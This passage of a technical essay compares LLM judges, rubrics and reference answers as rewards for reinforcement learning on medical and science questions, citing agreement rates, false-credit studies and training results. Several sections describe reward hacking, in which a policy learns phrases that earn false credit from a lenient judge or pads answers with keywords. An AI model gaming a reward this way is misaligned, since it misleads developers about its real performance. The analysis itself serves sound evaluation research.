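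Rao and Callison-Burch also had Gemini-3-Flash grade chemistry exams that teaching assistants had already marked. On one criterion, it agreed with them 93% of the time, yet κ was zero, because nearly every student had met the criterion and a judge that credited everyone would have agreed as often. On a criterion for partially explaining a concept, agreement was 16% and κ was −0.39. A separate criterion covered the full explanation, so the assistants probably reserved the partial criterion for students who hadn't met the full one, but the wording didn't tell the judge to do this.

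### How closely physicians agree

GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of about 0.71 on HealthBench is near the top of the range for physicians' agreement with each other, which runs from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). Physicians disagree in about 22.5% of cases, and no judge can agree with both sides. Differences in rubric design explain only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, while about 82% is specific to the individual case, so rewording the criteria would probably not bring physicians much closer together.

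*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, reports a macro-F1 of 0.756 between two physicians over 911 verdicts, with a κ of 0.51. It also compares English-language judges with physicians on 52 cases from the original HealthBench that have public physician verdicts. The judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, compared with 0.728 between the physicians themselves. On this evidence, model judges agree with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with each other.

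Matching physicians would not be enough to make a judge safe to train on. Physicians' disagreements depend largely on the case, so a policy would find them hard to exploit. A model judge, however, tends to repeat its mistakes on similar wording, and the policy has many chances to find that wording during training.

### Why false credits do more harm

Within a single training update, wrongly crediting a criterion can do as much damage as wrongly denying it. Under the strict judge, response A, which recommends the full 780 mEq, scored 0.38, and response B, which recommends the safe dose, scored 0.49. In a group with two responses of each kind, each A gets an advantage of −1. Suppose the A responses add that treatment "should proceed with care", and the judge wrongly credits this as an explanation of partial correction. Each A then scores 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, and its advantage becomes +1. If the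 judge instead wrongly marks the same criterion as unmet for B, B's score falls to 1.9/5.3, or 0.36, and A again scores higher.

Over many updates, false credit becomes more common and wrongful rejection becomes rarer. The policy repeats phrases that earn false credit. It also replaces wording that the judge wrongly rejects with wording that the judge accepts, which will often meet the criterion too. For example, if the judge wrongly rejects "three 50 mEq ampoules", the policy learns to write "150 mEq", which is the same dose.

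False rejections do serious harm when a judge rejects nearly every good response on a difficult criterion, because the policy then can't learn to meet that criterion. With negatively weighted pitfalls, the judge inflates the reward when it misses a fault.

### Whether a rubric helps a weak judge

A rubric should help a weak judge most, because it supplies knowledge that the judge lacks. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on 3,027 pairs of answers to HealthBench questions. Each pair contained a clinician-approved ideal answer and a copy that OpenAI's o3 had made worse. The model first planned how to degrade the answer, then rewrote it and listed the passages it had added and removed. For example, it might delete a safety warning, replace a specific dose with a vague one or insert outdated advice. People then checked that each copy was clearly worse but still plausible.

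Judges of different sizes rated every answer from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric. A judge was right about a pair of answers if it rated the clinician-approved one higher. Rubrics raised accuracy for every judge, and the smallest judges gained the most. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less.

This test probably overstates the benefit. A worsened copy differs from the original by a few deliberate changes, while two responses from a policy may differ in dozens of ways. Real errors are also often part of an otherwise consistent argument. The reference answer behind each rubric appears to have been the clinician-approved answer in the same pair. If so, the criteria listed the details that o3 might delete. Ties counted as failures, so some of the improvement may have come from helping the judge choose between 7 and 8.

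Training a model with a judge is a more realistic test of that judge. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with four judges, using whole-rubric scoring in one set of runs and direct scoring in the other.

| Judge | Policy's score, with rubric | Policy's score, direct scoring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | +2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2% | 25.4% | +0.8 |
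| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0% | 24.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7% | 22.0% | +4.7 |

The 7-billion-parameter judge gained the most from rubrics, as expected. With a rubric, it produced a better policy than the two larger Qwen judges, but repeated runs in this work can differ by more than a point, so that ranking means little. The gains for the 14B and 32B judges could also be run-to-run variation. Rubrics clearly helped the weakest judge and probably helped GPT-4o-mini. Neither experiment tested a judge with the reference answer but no rubric, so some of the benefit may have come from telling the judge the correct answer.

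### Comparing judges with a frontier panel

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for their main results. In May 2026, some of the same researchers and others at Scale AI measured how often it errs (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions that came with rubrics from Li, Zhao and colleagues' RubricHub. They then compared each candidate judge's verdicts with the majority verdicts of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The error columns show errors as shares of all verdicts.

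| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False credits, medicine | False credits, science | False rejections, medicine | False rejections, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
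| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The medical figures make the weaker judges look better than they are. In a related analysis, the untrained policy met only about 30% of the medical criteria by weight. If the same share applies here, a judge that rejected everything would agree with the panel about 70% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did. More than half of the criteria that Qwen3-30B-A3B marked as met would actually be unmet, compared with about 30% for GPT-4o-mini and 15% for GPT-OSS-120B.

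A panel of models can also be wrong, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field.

| Judge | Macro-F1, medicine | Macro-F1, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| The three panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |

By this standard, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, was as good a judge as the frontier models. GPT-4o-mini was 4 to 6 points behind it, but 9 to 16 points behind when the panel set the standard. The two comparisons use different measures, and the experts marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are probably unlike those of a small policy. But strong models may also share tendencies in judging that experts don't have. If so, agreement with the panel exaggerates how much better the stronger judges are.

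Choosing a better judge helps more than asking a weak one several times. On the chatbot data of Rao and Callison-Burch, κ averaged 0.68 for Gemini-3-Flash, 0.46 for GPT-5.4-nano and about zero for Llama-3.1-8B. Combining three or five runs of Gemini-3-Flash raised its exact agreement by at most 1.1 points, and a majority vote among the three models did worse than Gemini-3-Flash alone. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each set-up only once, but the differences between models are too large to be noise.

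### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies in medicine and science with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They collected all 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit but none of the three panel members did. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence explaining why the training judge's decision was wrong, and a smaller model sorted these explanations into three categories.

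In 36.0% of cases, the judge credited a compound criterion that the response only partly met. One such criterion required an explanation of at least three items, and the judge accepted several examples without checking that each was explained. The lenient verdict on response A is the same kind of error, since the calculation steps received credit even though the response didn't give an adjusted dose.

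In 34.6%, the judge treated unstated content as if the response had stated it. In one case it confirmed that the response made a recommendation but did not confirm that the response explained why the recommendation was necessary. On the bicarbonate question, a response might recommend 150 mEq "to begin with" without explaining why correction should be partial, and a judge that knows some medicine might supply the reason itself.

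The remaining 29.4% involved loose matching, where the judge accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. For instance, a response that describes the dangers of untreated acidosis might get credit for mentioning the dangers of overcorrection.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the false credits come from basic limits of checking responses against rubrics, not from weaknesses of one model. However, all the runs used RubricHub's criteria, so the proportions may partly reflect how those criteria were written.

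The wording of the criteria matters. In 16.6% of the cases, the judge found the main claim but overlooked a missing reason, contrast or qualifier. Counting the partly met compound criteria as well, the judge checked only part of a requirement in 52.6% of the cases. The grading prompt already told judges to give credit only if every part was met, so splitting these criteria might work better than repeating the instruction. However, splitting them would also give the policy more easy points to collect. ProRubric instead groups criteria, so it relies on judges to check every part, which they often fail to do.

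Some of these apparent errors are choices about what a criterion means. Under the default judge prompt in Rao and Callison-Burch's software, a response can satisfy a criterion implicitly, "through context, tone, or logical implication". That may be fair for grading a student, but in training, where the policy tries thousands of variations, it encourages the policy to hint at content instead of stating it.

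### Credit that survives deletion

If a judge gives credit because a response contains the required content, removing that content should remove the credit. Fan and Yoon (*MetaRubric*, October 2026) tested this on 1,000 responses that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each response, one with everything needed to meet the criterion removed and the other with only generic statements irrelevant to the criterion removed.

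| Judge | Credits kept after deleting required content | Credits kept after deleting generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, removing the required content eliminated only 11 percentage points more of the credits than removing irrelevant text. Fan and Yoon call credit for absent content "vacuous credit". In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives credit.

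The 82% does not estimate GPT-4o-mini's overall rate of false credits. Some of the original credits were probably already false, so there was nothing relevant to delete, and GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in other responses. The edited responses also stay on topic, while an ordinary response may fail a criterion by never addressing its subject. GPT-4o-mini can therefore give false credits in only 10% of its medical verdicts and still accept most near misses. Near misses matter more as training proceeds, because a policy can often learn to raise the right subject before it learns to give the right answer.

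Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge score each criterion three times, from 0 to 1. One score measures whether the response satisfies the criterion, another whether it contains the required information or action, and the third whether the response and the permitted evidence support the verdict. The credit is the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

A response that gives the wrong sample size for a study covers the required subject but doesn't satisfy the criterion, so it earns little. A response that omits the sample size should get a low coverage score even if the judge scores satisfaction leniently.

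Taking the minimum of the three scores helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose each score would wrongly pass an unmet criterion 20% of the time. All three would pass it only 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but still 20% of the time if the same misreading caused all three errors. Since one judge produces all three scores, the actual rate is probably in between. Taking the minimum also increases false rejections. If each score correctly passes a met criterion 95% of the time and errors are independent, all three would pass it only 86% of the time.

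Fan and Yoon also use a check that doesn't depend on the judge. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, is given only the response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts the response should contain. Part of the policy's reward depends on how many it answers correctly. The method also revises vague criteria during training and adjusts their weights. For example, it changes "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

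On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest questions, the full method beat ordinary GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points across three small models. The gain was 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B, and removing the evidence checks lowered that model's score by 1.2 points. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant, scored slightly higher than the full method on the same model, 13.3 against 13.0. Each result comes from a single run, so these scores are much weaker evidence that the remedy works than the deletion test is that the problem exists.

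### One call or many

A judge can check each criterion in a separate call or return a list of separate verdicts in one call. Both methods differ from whole-rubric scoring, where the judge gives only one overall rating. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend separate calls so that a good impression on one criterion doesn't influence the next, but they don't test this against a single call. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges of instruction following, finds separate calls more accurate, probably because a judge with a long list overlooks items. It also finds that judges do better when they reason before answering. The difference between separate calls and a single call seems small in medicine, where agreement with medical experts changed by less than 1.5 points when Mahmoud and colleagues switched from one call to separate calls.

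Judging each criterion in a separate call costs more than judging them all in one, though not in proportion to the number of calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that separate calls cost 1.82 times as much as a single request for one judge and 1.56 times as much for another. Without the discount that providers give for repeated text, the ratios rise to 2.36 and 1.83. In a training experiment in *MatrixReward*, the judge compared eight responses in pairs. Judging each criterion separately took 112 calls per group and used 2.00 billion tokens in total, while making one call per pair took 28 calls and used 0.52 billion. The policy averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks when trained with separate calls and 62.2 when trained with one call per pair.

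The price of a verdict depends heavily on the judge and on the length of the response. Rao and Callison-Burch spent $130 on 5,586 separate verdicts about long research reports, half by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and half by Gemini-3-Flash. Each verdict cost about 4 cents with Sonnet and 0.7 cents with Gemini. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, and in three-quarters of their disagreements Gemini gave credit and Sonnet did not. No expert checked which judge was right in these cases, but leniency is the riskier fault in a judge used for training.

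Judging a small training run with the same software cost about $12. The run had 50 steps, each with 32 questions and eight responses per question, and each response was judged on an average of 7.4 criteria. That makes about 95,000 verdicts, at roughly a hundredth of a cent each. The policy's average score on validation questions rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best checkpoint, which Rao and Callison-Burch chose using those same questions. When GPT-5.4-mini judged fresh responses, the gain was only 0.023 and could easily have been due to chance.

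Larger runs need far more verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training set has 12,519 questions, and five passes with 16 responses per question produce about a million responses. With around 26 criteria per question, the judge must give about 26 million verdicts. At the rate of the $12 run, a separate call for each verdict would cost about $3,300 in total, and several times that with a more expensive judge or longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues put all the criteria for a response in one call.

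### A test before training

A developer can test candidate judges with at most a few hundred hours of expert time, depending on the length of the responses. The following procedure combines the methods above with those of two recent medical benchmarks.

1. Collect realistic responses. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used 159 questions, three for each of 53 conditions. For a training run, most responses should come from the starting policy, with some from a stronger model to represent what the policy may write later. Worsened copies can supplement these responses but shouldn't replace them.

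2. Have experts mark every criterion. The same benchmark used three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics and who saw neither one another's verdicts nor the judge's. A fourth settled disagreements when the other physicians' verdicts served as the standard for testing one of them.

3. Compare each judge with the experts. The benchmark accepts a judge if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is too generous for a small test, because fewer verdicts make the interval wider and let a worse judge pass. A developer should require the first.

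4. Count false credits separately, as a share of the criteria that the experts marked as unmet. With 150 questions, 7.5 criteria each and 70% of them unmet, there are about 790 chances for a false credit. A measured rate of 10% would then have a standard error of about one point, or somewhat more, since errors on the same response tend to occur together.

5. Read the false credits and repair the criteria behind them. Splitting a compound item or replacing "considers" with "asks" may cost less than a better judge. Then delete the required content from some correctly credited responses and check that the credit disappears.

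6. Compare separate calls with a single call on the same responses, and choose the cheapest arrangement that is not clearly worse. *JHealthBench-L* applied a similar rule to nine candidate judges. Among those not clearly worse than the best, it preferred a model that its own laboratory could run, and after that the cheapest commercial one.

7. Keep a second judge, from a different developer, out of the training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that false credits made up a growing share of newly earned credits when the training judge was weak, so the second judge and the experts should also check samples from later in the run.

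## Would scoring against the reference answer do as well?

Reference scoring gives the judge the expert's answer but no rubric. If it trains a policy as good as one trained with rubrics, developers can skip the work of writing, testing and weighting criteria.

### The main experiment

Gunjal and colleagues compared the two rewards directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 responses per question, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge throughout. They tested policies trained on the medical questions on HealthBench, and policies trained on the science questions on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice test of hard science. They compared five rewards:

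- Direct scoring, where the judge sees only the question and the response.
- Reference scoring, where the judge rates how well the response compares with the reference in accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness.
- Fixed generic criteria, where the judge checks every response for the same four qualities: correct, complete, concise and useful in practice.
- Weighted-sum scoring with a rubric for each question.
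- Whole-rubric scoring with the same rubrics.

The most informative comparison is between reference scoring and whole-rubric scoring. Both use one judge call to produce one rating from 1 to 10, so they differ only in whether the judge reads the expert's answer or a list of criteria drawn from it.

The scores below come from an online summary of the ICLR 2026 version of the paper by Gunjal and colleagues.

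| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7 | 31.7 |
| Fixed generic criteria | 12.5 | 31.7 |
| Direct scoring | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Reference scoring | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| Weighted-sum scoring | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| Whole-rubric scoring | 31.2 | 37.6 |

Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over direct scoring of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond in their conference abstract. The overall HealthBench scores in the table imply a gain of 22%, so the 31% may be the gain on one of the five qualities that HealthBench also scores separately.

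Whole-rubric scoring beat reference scoring by 2.3 points on HealthBench and 1.1 on GPQA-Diamond, relative gains of 8% and 3%. Gunjal and colleagues call these gains "small but consistent". Weighted-sum scoring beat reference scoring by less than a point on each test.

Differences this small could come from chance. On GPQA-Diamond, the researchers tested each trained model ten times with the answer options in different orders, and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the ten scores. Those intervals reflect variation from reordering the options, but not from retraining the model. The benchmark has 198 questions, so a lead of 1.1 points is about two more correct answers. On HealthBench, a policy trained with whole-rubric scoring and GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached only 27.9% in a separate comparison of judges, below the 28.9% for reference scoring. The two experiments may have differed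 in other ways, but this result still makes the lead of 2.3 points doubtful.

Generic criteria scored half as high as direct scoring on HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues attribute the poor result for generic criteria to the lack of requirements specific to each question, but direct scoring lacks them too. The form of the reward may be part of the reason. Four yes-or-no criteria with equal weights allow only five possible rewards, so many groups of 16 responses probably had few differences in reward for GRPO to learn from. One of the four criteria also rewards concision, which doesn't help on a test with many criteria for completeness.

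### Training on physicians' answers

In their HealthBench experiment on physicians' answers, Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies without rubrics. The table shows these results alongside two of the rubric results given earlier.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the physicians' answers | 20.4% |
| Direct scoring | 23.9% |
| Reference scoring | 31.7% |
| Whole-rubric scoring, criteria written without the physician's answer | 32.0% |
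| Whole-rubric scoring, criteria written with it | 35.9% |

Showing the judge the physician's answer raised the score by 7.8 points over direct scoring. Replacing that answer with a rubric based on it added another 4.2. So the answer alone gave about two-thirds of the rubric's advantage over direct scoring. The 4.2-point difference is larger than the variation between similar runs in this work, but it comes from one run of each method.

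Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method, which used criteria written without the physician's answer, beat reference scoring by 0.3 points. They write that it "significantly surpasses" reference scoring, but such a small lead suggests that a rubric written from o3-mini's own knowledge helped the judge about as much as a physician's answer did.

This suggests that the 4.2-point gain is confounded. The rubric written with the physician's answer drew on both the physician's and o3-mini's knowledge, while the judge in reference scoring had only the physician's answer and its own knowledge. Since physicians' answers score poorly on HealthBench's criteria, a judge that treats one as the standard is unlikely to reward details missing from that answer. Supervised fine-tuning scored 3.5 points below even direct scoring, which also suggests that the physicians' answers were poor examples to train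 on for this test.

A fairer comparison would have o3-mini expand each physician's answer and then use the expanded answer as the reference. If reference scoring still fell 4 points short, the benefit would come from the list of criteria itself. If the gap closed, the benefit would have come from what o3-mini added.

### The advantage of a test made of rubrics

A policy trained on rubrics tends to have an advantage on HealthBench because the benchmark scores answers in much the same way. During training, the policy learns to cover a list of separate points about a medical question, and HealthBench then grades its answers against another list, written by physicians. The two lists will often overlap. Even where they don't, a policy that has learned to mention many relevant things will meet more criteria by chance.

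Most criteria in both evaluation and training reward adding something. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria as presence-based, meaning a response meets them by including something, and 22.5% as absence-based. In the rubrics they used for training, the shares were 90.2% and 8.6%. Only 13% of the criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics are pitfalls, so their policy also had much more to gain from adding content than from avoiding mistakes.

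Scoring against the reference answer creates a different incentive from rubric scoring, because a response may earn nothing for further additions once it covers what the expert covered. This could lead to answers that are better for patients but score lower on HealthBench.

The judge adds to the problem because GPT-4o-mini scored the policies in both training and the final test, although HealthBench normally uses GPT-4.1. All the policies could learn what GPT-4o-mini generally scores highly, but only the rubric-trained ones were rewarded for getting it to mark specific criteria as met. In the deletion test, GPT-4o-mini often gave credit for a criterion even after the required content had been removed.

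GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems because each question has a fixed correct option. There, the advantage of whole-rubric scoring over reference scoring shrank to about two questions.

### The case for using the answer itself

Scoring against the reference answer avoids the generator call that writes the rubric, but that is only one call per question, while training takes at least 16 judge calls each time the question comes up. Whole-rubric scoring needs no more judge calls than reference scoring.

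The stronger argument for reference scoring is that a rubric generator can introduce mistakes. Reference scoring avoids reversed pitfalls, a criterion that gives the deficit as 78 mEq, and badly chosen weights. On the bicarbonate question, a judge that reads the expert's full answer can see that the calculation leads up to a warning and that the recommended dose is 150 mEq, not 780. It would probably rank the safe response above the dangerous one, which the weighted sum failed to do under a lenient judge. It could also accept "three 50 mEq ampoules" or give credit for advising a repeat blood test.

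A developer who finds a bad criterion in a rubric can correct it once for all future responses, whereas a recurring error in the judge's scoring is harder to locate. Reference scoring also depends more on how complete the reference is. A response to the boric acid question that names ethanol without an explanation matches the one-line reference perfectly. A careful judge might detect the omission from the question, but the rubric includes the explanation as an explicit criterion.

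### How judges use a reference

A reference helps a judge more when the prompt explains how to use it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this with 11 open models as judges. The judges chose the better of two responses in five datasets of human-labelled pairs. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second response.

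| Method | Average accuracy of the 11 judges |
|---|---|
| Existing prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Improved prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Existing prompts with a reference | 74.0% to 74.8% |
| Prompt that explains how to use the reference | 79.1% |

The best prompt tells the judge to check facts against the reference, consider why the reference succeeds, and compare how closely each response matches it. Including the reference without these instructions improved accuracy by only one or two points. The prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used for reference scoring falls between the two. It calls the reference a benchmark and lists four qualities to compare, but it doesn't tell the judge to check individual facts. A better prompt might have raised the score they got with this method.

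Small judges gained the most from references, as they did from rubrics. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, accuracy rose from 60.1% with the existing prompt to 77.5% with the best one. The improved prompt reached 72.3% without a reference, so the reference accounts for about 5 of the 17 points. Llama-3.1-70B improved by less than one point overall. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a reference alone would have given Gunjal and colleagues' small judges some of the help that rubrics did.

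GRPO needs a score for each response, and Shi and colleagues also tested judges that rated one response at a time from 1 to 5. They counted a judge as correct if it gave the better response a higher rating. A reference raised the average accuracy of the 11 judges from 67.8% to 73.6%, and that of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 80.0% to 81.7%. So a reference also helps with the kind of judging that reinforcement learning uses, although the benefit is small for stronger judges.

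Better references help those stronger judges too. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, GPT-4o judged 85.4% correctly with no reference, 86.8% with its own reference answers and 88.4% after people had corrected some of those answers. References from a weak 7-billion-parameter model barely helped Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 83.4% with them and 83.2% without. An expert's answer therefore helps a strong judge more than another model's answer does, provided that the expert's answer is better than what the judge would write.

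The best prompt instructs the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which would be risky in medicine. This probably prevents padding on general questions, but the bicarbonate expert didn't mention repeating the blood test, and a judge following this instruction could mark down a response that did.

### Training with reference-guided judges

Shi and colleagues next used these judges in training. They had DeepSeek-V3 write reference answers to 60,000 general instructions, for about $40 in total. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B to copy the references. Each model then wrote five new responses to every instruction and acted as its own judge, comparing all ten pairs. The researchers used the best and worst responses for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred response in a pair more likely and the other less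 likely.

They tested the models on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, and on ArenaHard.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, ArenaHard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the references only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO, judge without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
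| Then DPO, judge with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Adding the reference to the judge's prompt improved all four results, by 2.3 to 5.6 points. The smallest gain, for Qwen on ArenaHard, is within the test's margin of error. The models had already trained on the same references, so the gains show that an expert-style answer can still be useful for judging after a model has learned to imitate it. Scoring answers by their word overlap with the reference was much less effective, especially on AlpacaEval.

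The benefit was largest for coding and mathematics, where one can often tell whether a response is correct by comparing it with a reference. For creative tasks, the benefit was smaller with Qwen but still considerable with Llama. Questions about drug doses are probably more like coding and mathematics than creative tasks, but Shi and colleagues leave specialised fields to future work.

These experiments don't include a rubric, so they can't show whether rubrics or reference scoring provide the better reward. They do show that any comparison should use a well-designed prompt for reference scoring, and that beating direct scoring is too low a standard for rubrics when an expert's answer is already available.

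### Matching a final answer

If the expert's answer is a diagnosis or a number, a verifier can check whether the policy reached the same one, without making a full comparison. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, extended this approach from mathematics to subjects including medicine, law and economics. They removed the incorrect options from 638,000 college-level multiple-choice exam questions and kept the correct option as the reference answer.

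A fixed rule can check only some of these answers. Just 45.4% of the questions across subjects had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify, compared with 60.3% of the mathematics questions. Su and colleagues therefore used a language model as the verifier. It reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, then returns 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. In a softer version, the reward depends on how likely the verifier was to give its verdict:

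r = P(1) if the verdict is 1, and r = 1 − P(0) if the verdict is 0

A response that the verifier judges a match with probability 0.9 receives a reward of 0.9, while one it judges a mismatch with probability 0.8 receives 0.2. This gives GRPO finer differences between responses than a reward of 0 or 1 would, but those differences reflect the verifier's confidence rather than partial correctness.

The check is easy enough for different models to agree on. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o reached a κ above 0.88 on the questions across subjects. That is far higher than physicians and model judges usually reach on HealthBench's criteria, but it doesn't show that either model was right. The verifier's size still mattered in training on mathematics, where policies reached 62.7% with a 72-billion-parameter verifier and 58.8% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

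Even simple matching against the reference answer can improve a model considerably. Su and colleagues used a rule that checked whether the response contained the reference answer, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 43.4% to 57.2% on mathematics and from 15.0% to 24.2% across subjects. Rewarding word overlap instead lowered its mathematics accuracy from 43.4% to 41.7%.

This method fails on long answers because it discards most of the response. Suppose a response to the bicarbonate question recommends 150 mEq, explains why, and ends with a line about monitoring the patient. A verifier that reads only the last line misses the dose. If the last line contains the dose, the response gets full credit even if everything before it is wrong. Letting the verifier read the whole response would help it find the dose, but a single verdict still can't distinguish a response that omits a warning from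 one that gets everything wrong.

### The policy's own probability

Another way to avoid a judge is to measure how well the policy's reasoning leads to the expert's answer. The policy writes its reasoning, and the training code appends the reference answer. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the words of the reference. Good reasoning about the bicarbonate question should make "150 mEq" a more likely continuation than "780 mEq". Two methods from 2025, VeriFree and RLPR, use this reward.

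Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, point out that the original tests of both methods used reference answers of only about ten words. Length matters because the probabilities of the words multiply. If the policy gives each word a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer has a probability of 0.35, and a 200-word answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. In a long answer, small changes in wording can therefore outweigh any difference in the reasoning.

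Averaging the probabilities avoids this collapse, but it gives the important words little weight in a long answer. Suppose better reasoning raises the probability of the correct dose from 0.1 to 0.9. The average rises by 0.08 in a ten-word answer but by only 0.004 in a 200-word answer. Changes in the probabilities of the other 199 words, most of which have little to do with the dose, can easily move the average by more than that.

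Long answers raise another difficulty because there are many good ways to phrase a page of medical advice. A policy may assign a low probability to the expert's phrasing even when it would give the same advice. The reward also isn't computed from the answer the policy would have written after its reasoning, which is what a patient would read.

### Keywords in the right order

Jiang and colleagues propose a reward for longer answers that needs no judge during training. A language model first picks out the key points of a reference answer and then extracts short keywords for each point, which together make up about 15% of the text. The training code finds those keywords in each response and compares their order with the order in the reference. For each key point,

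score = length of the longest shared sequence / the larger of the two keyword counts

The shared sequence can skip keywords but must keep their order. The content reward is the average over the key points. A second reward, with equal weight, comes from small programs that check style, such as whether the response is similar to the reference in length and format. Jiang and colleagues call the method RLVRR.

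Suppose the keywords for the bicarbonate dose are "780 mEq", "partial correction", "150 mEq" and "4 hours", in that order. The table applies the formula to some invented responses.

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| "A partial correction is safer, so give 150 mEq over 4 hours." | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| "Give 150 mEq over 4 hours, since a partial correction is safer." | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| "The deficit is 780 mEq. A partial correction of 150 mEq over 4 hours is too little, so give it all." | 4/4 = 1.00 |

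The first two responses give identical advice but get different scores, and the dangerous response gets full marks. Longer answers make both errors more likely, because they can present their points in more orders and have more room to qualify or reject what they mention. Using several references helps with the first error but not the second, because the program still can't distinguish recommending a dose from rejecting it. Jiang and colleagues use three references and keep the best score for each key point.

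Requiring the right order prevents one simple form of reward hacking. A response that repeats all four keywords three times has 12 matches but shares a sequence of only four with the reference, so it scores 4/12, or 0.33. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords present, the policy wrote extremely long answers to include more of them. The average score of Qwen2.5-3B over five general benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly lower than with no content reward.

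Jiang and colleagues also compared their method with several others on the same 10,000 general questions, using reference answers from GPT-4o-mini. The rubric version followed Gunjal and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether responses met a checklist. The last column shows how much longer each training step took for the 3B model than with random rewards.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Extra time |
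|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.7 | 36.3 | – |
| GRPO, word overlap | 23.8 | 31.6 | 0.7% |
| GRPO, policy's own probability (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 | 6.4% |
| GRPO, rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 6.1% |
| GRPO, ordered keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 | 0.7% |

The probability reward did better on these open-ended questions than the arithmetic might suggest, but it barely improved on copying the references. The rubric judge scored only 0.8 and 0.5 points higher than the probability reward.

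RLVRR's lead over the rubric judge is larger, but it seems to come mainly from its style checks. Without them, the 3B model averaged 28.3, the same as with the rubric judge. For the 7B model, about two-thirds of the lead came from two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and FollowBench. Programs that check length and formatting are well suited to teaching instruction following. All these policies started as base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they may have spent much of the training learning the normal form of an answer.

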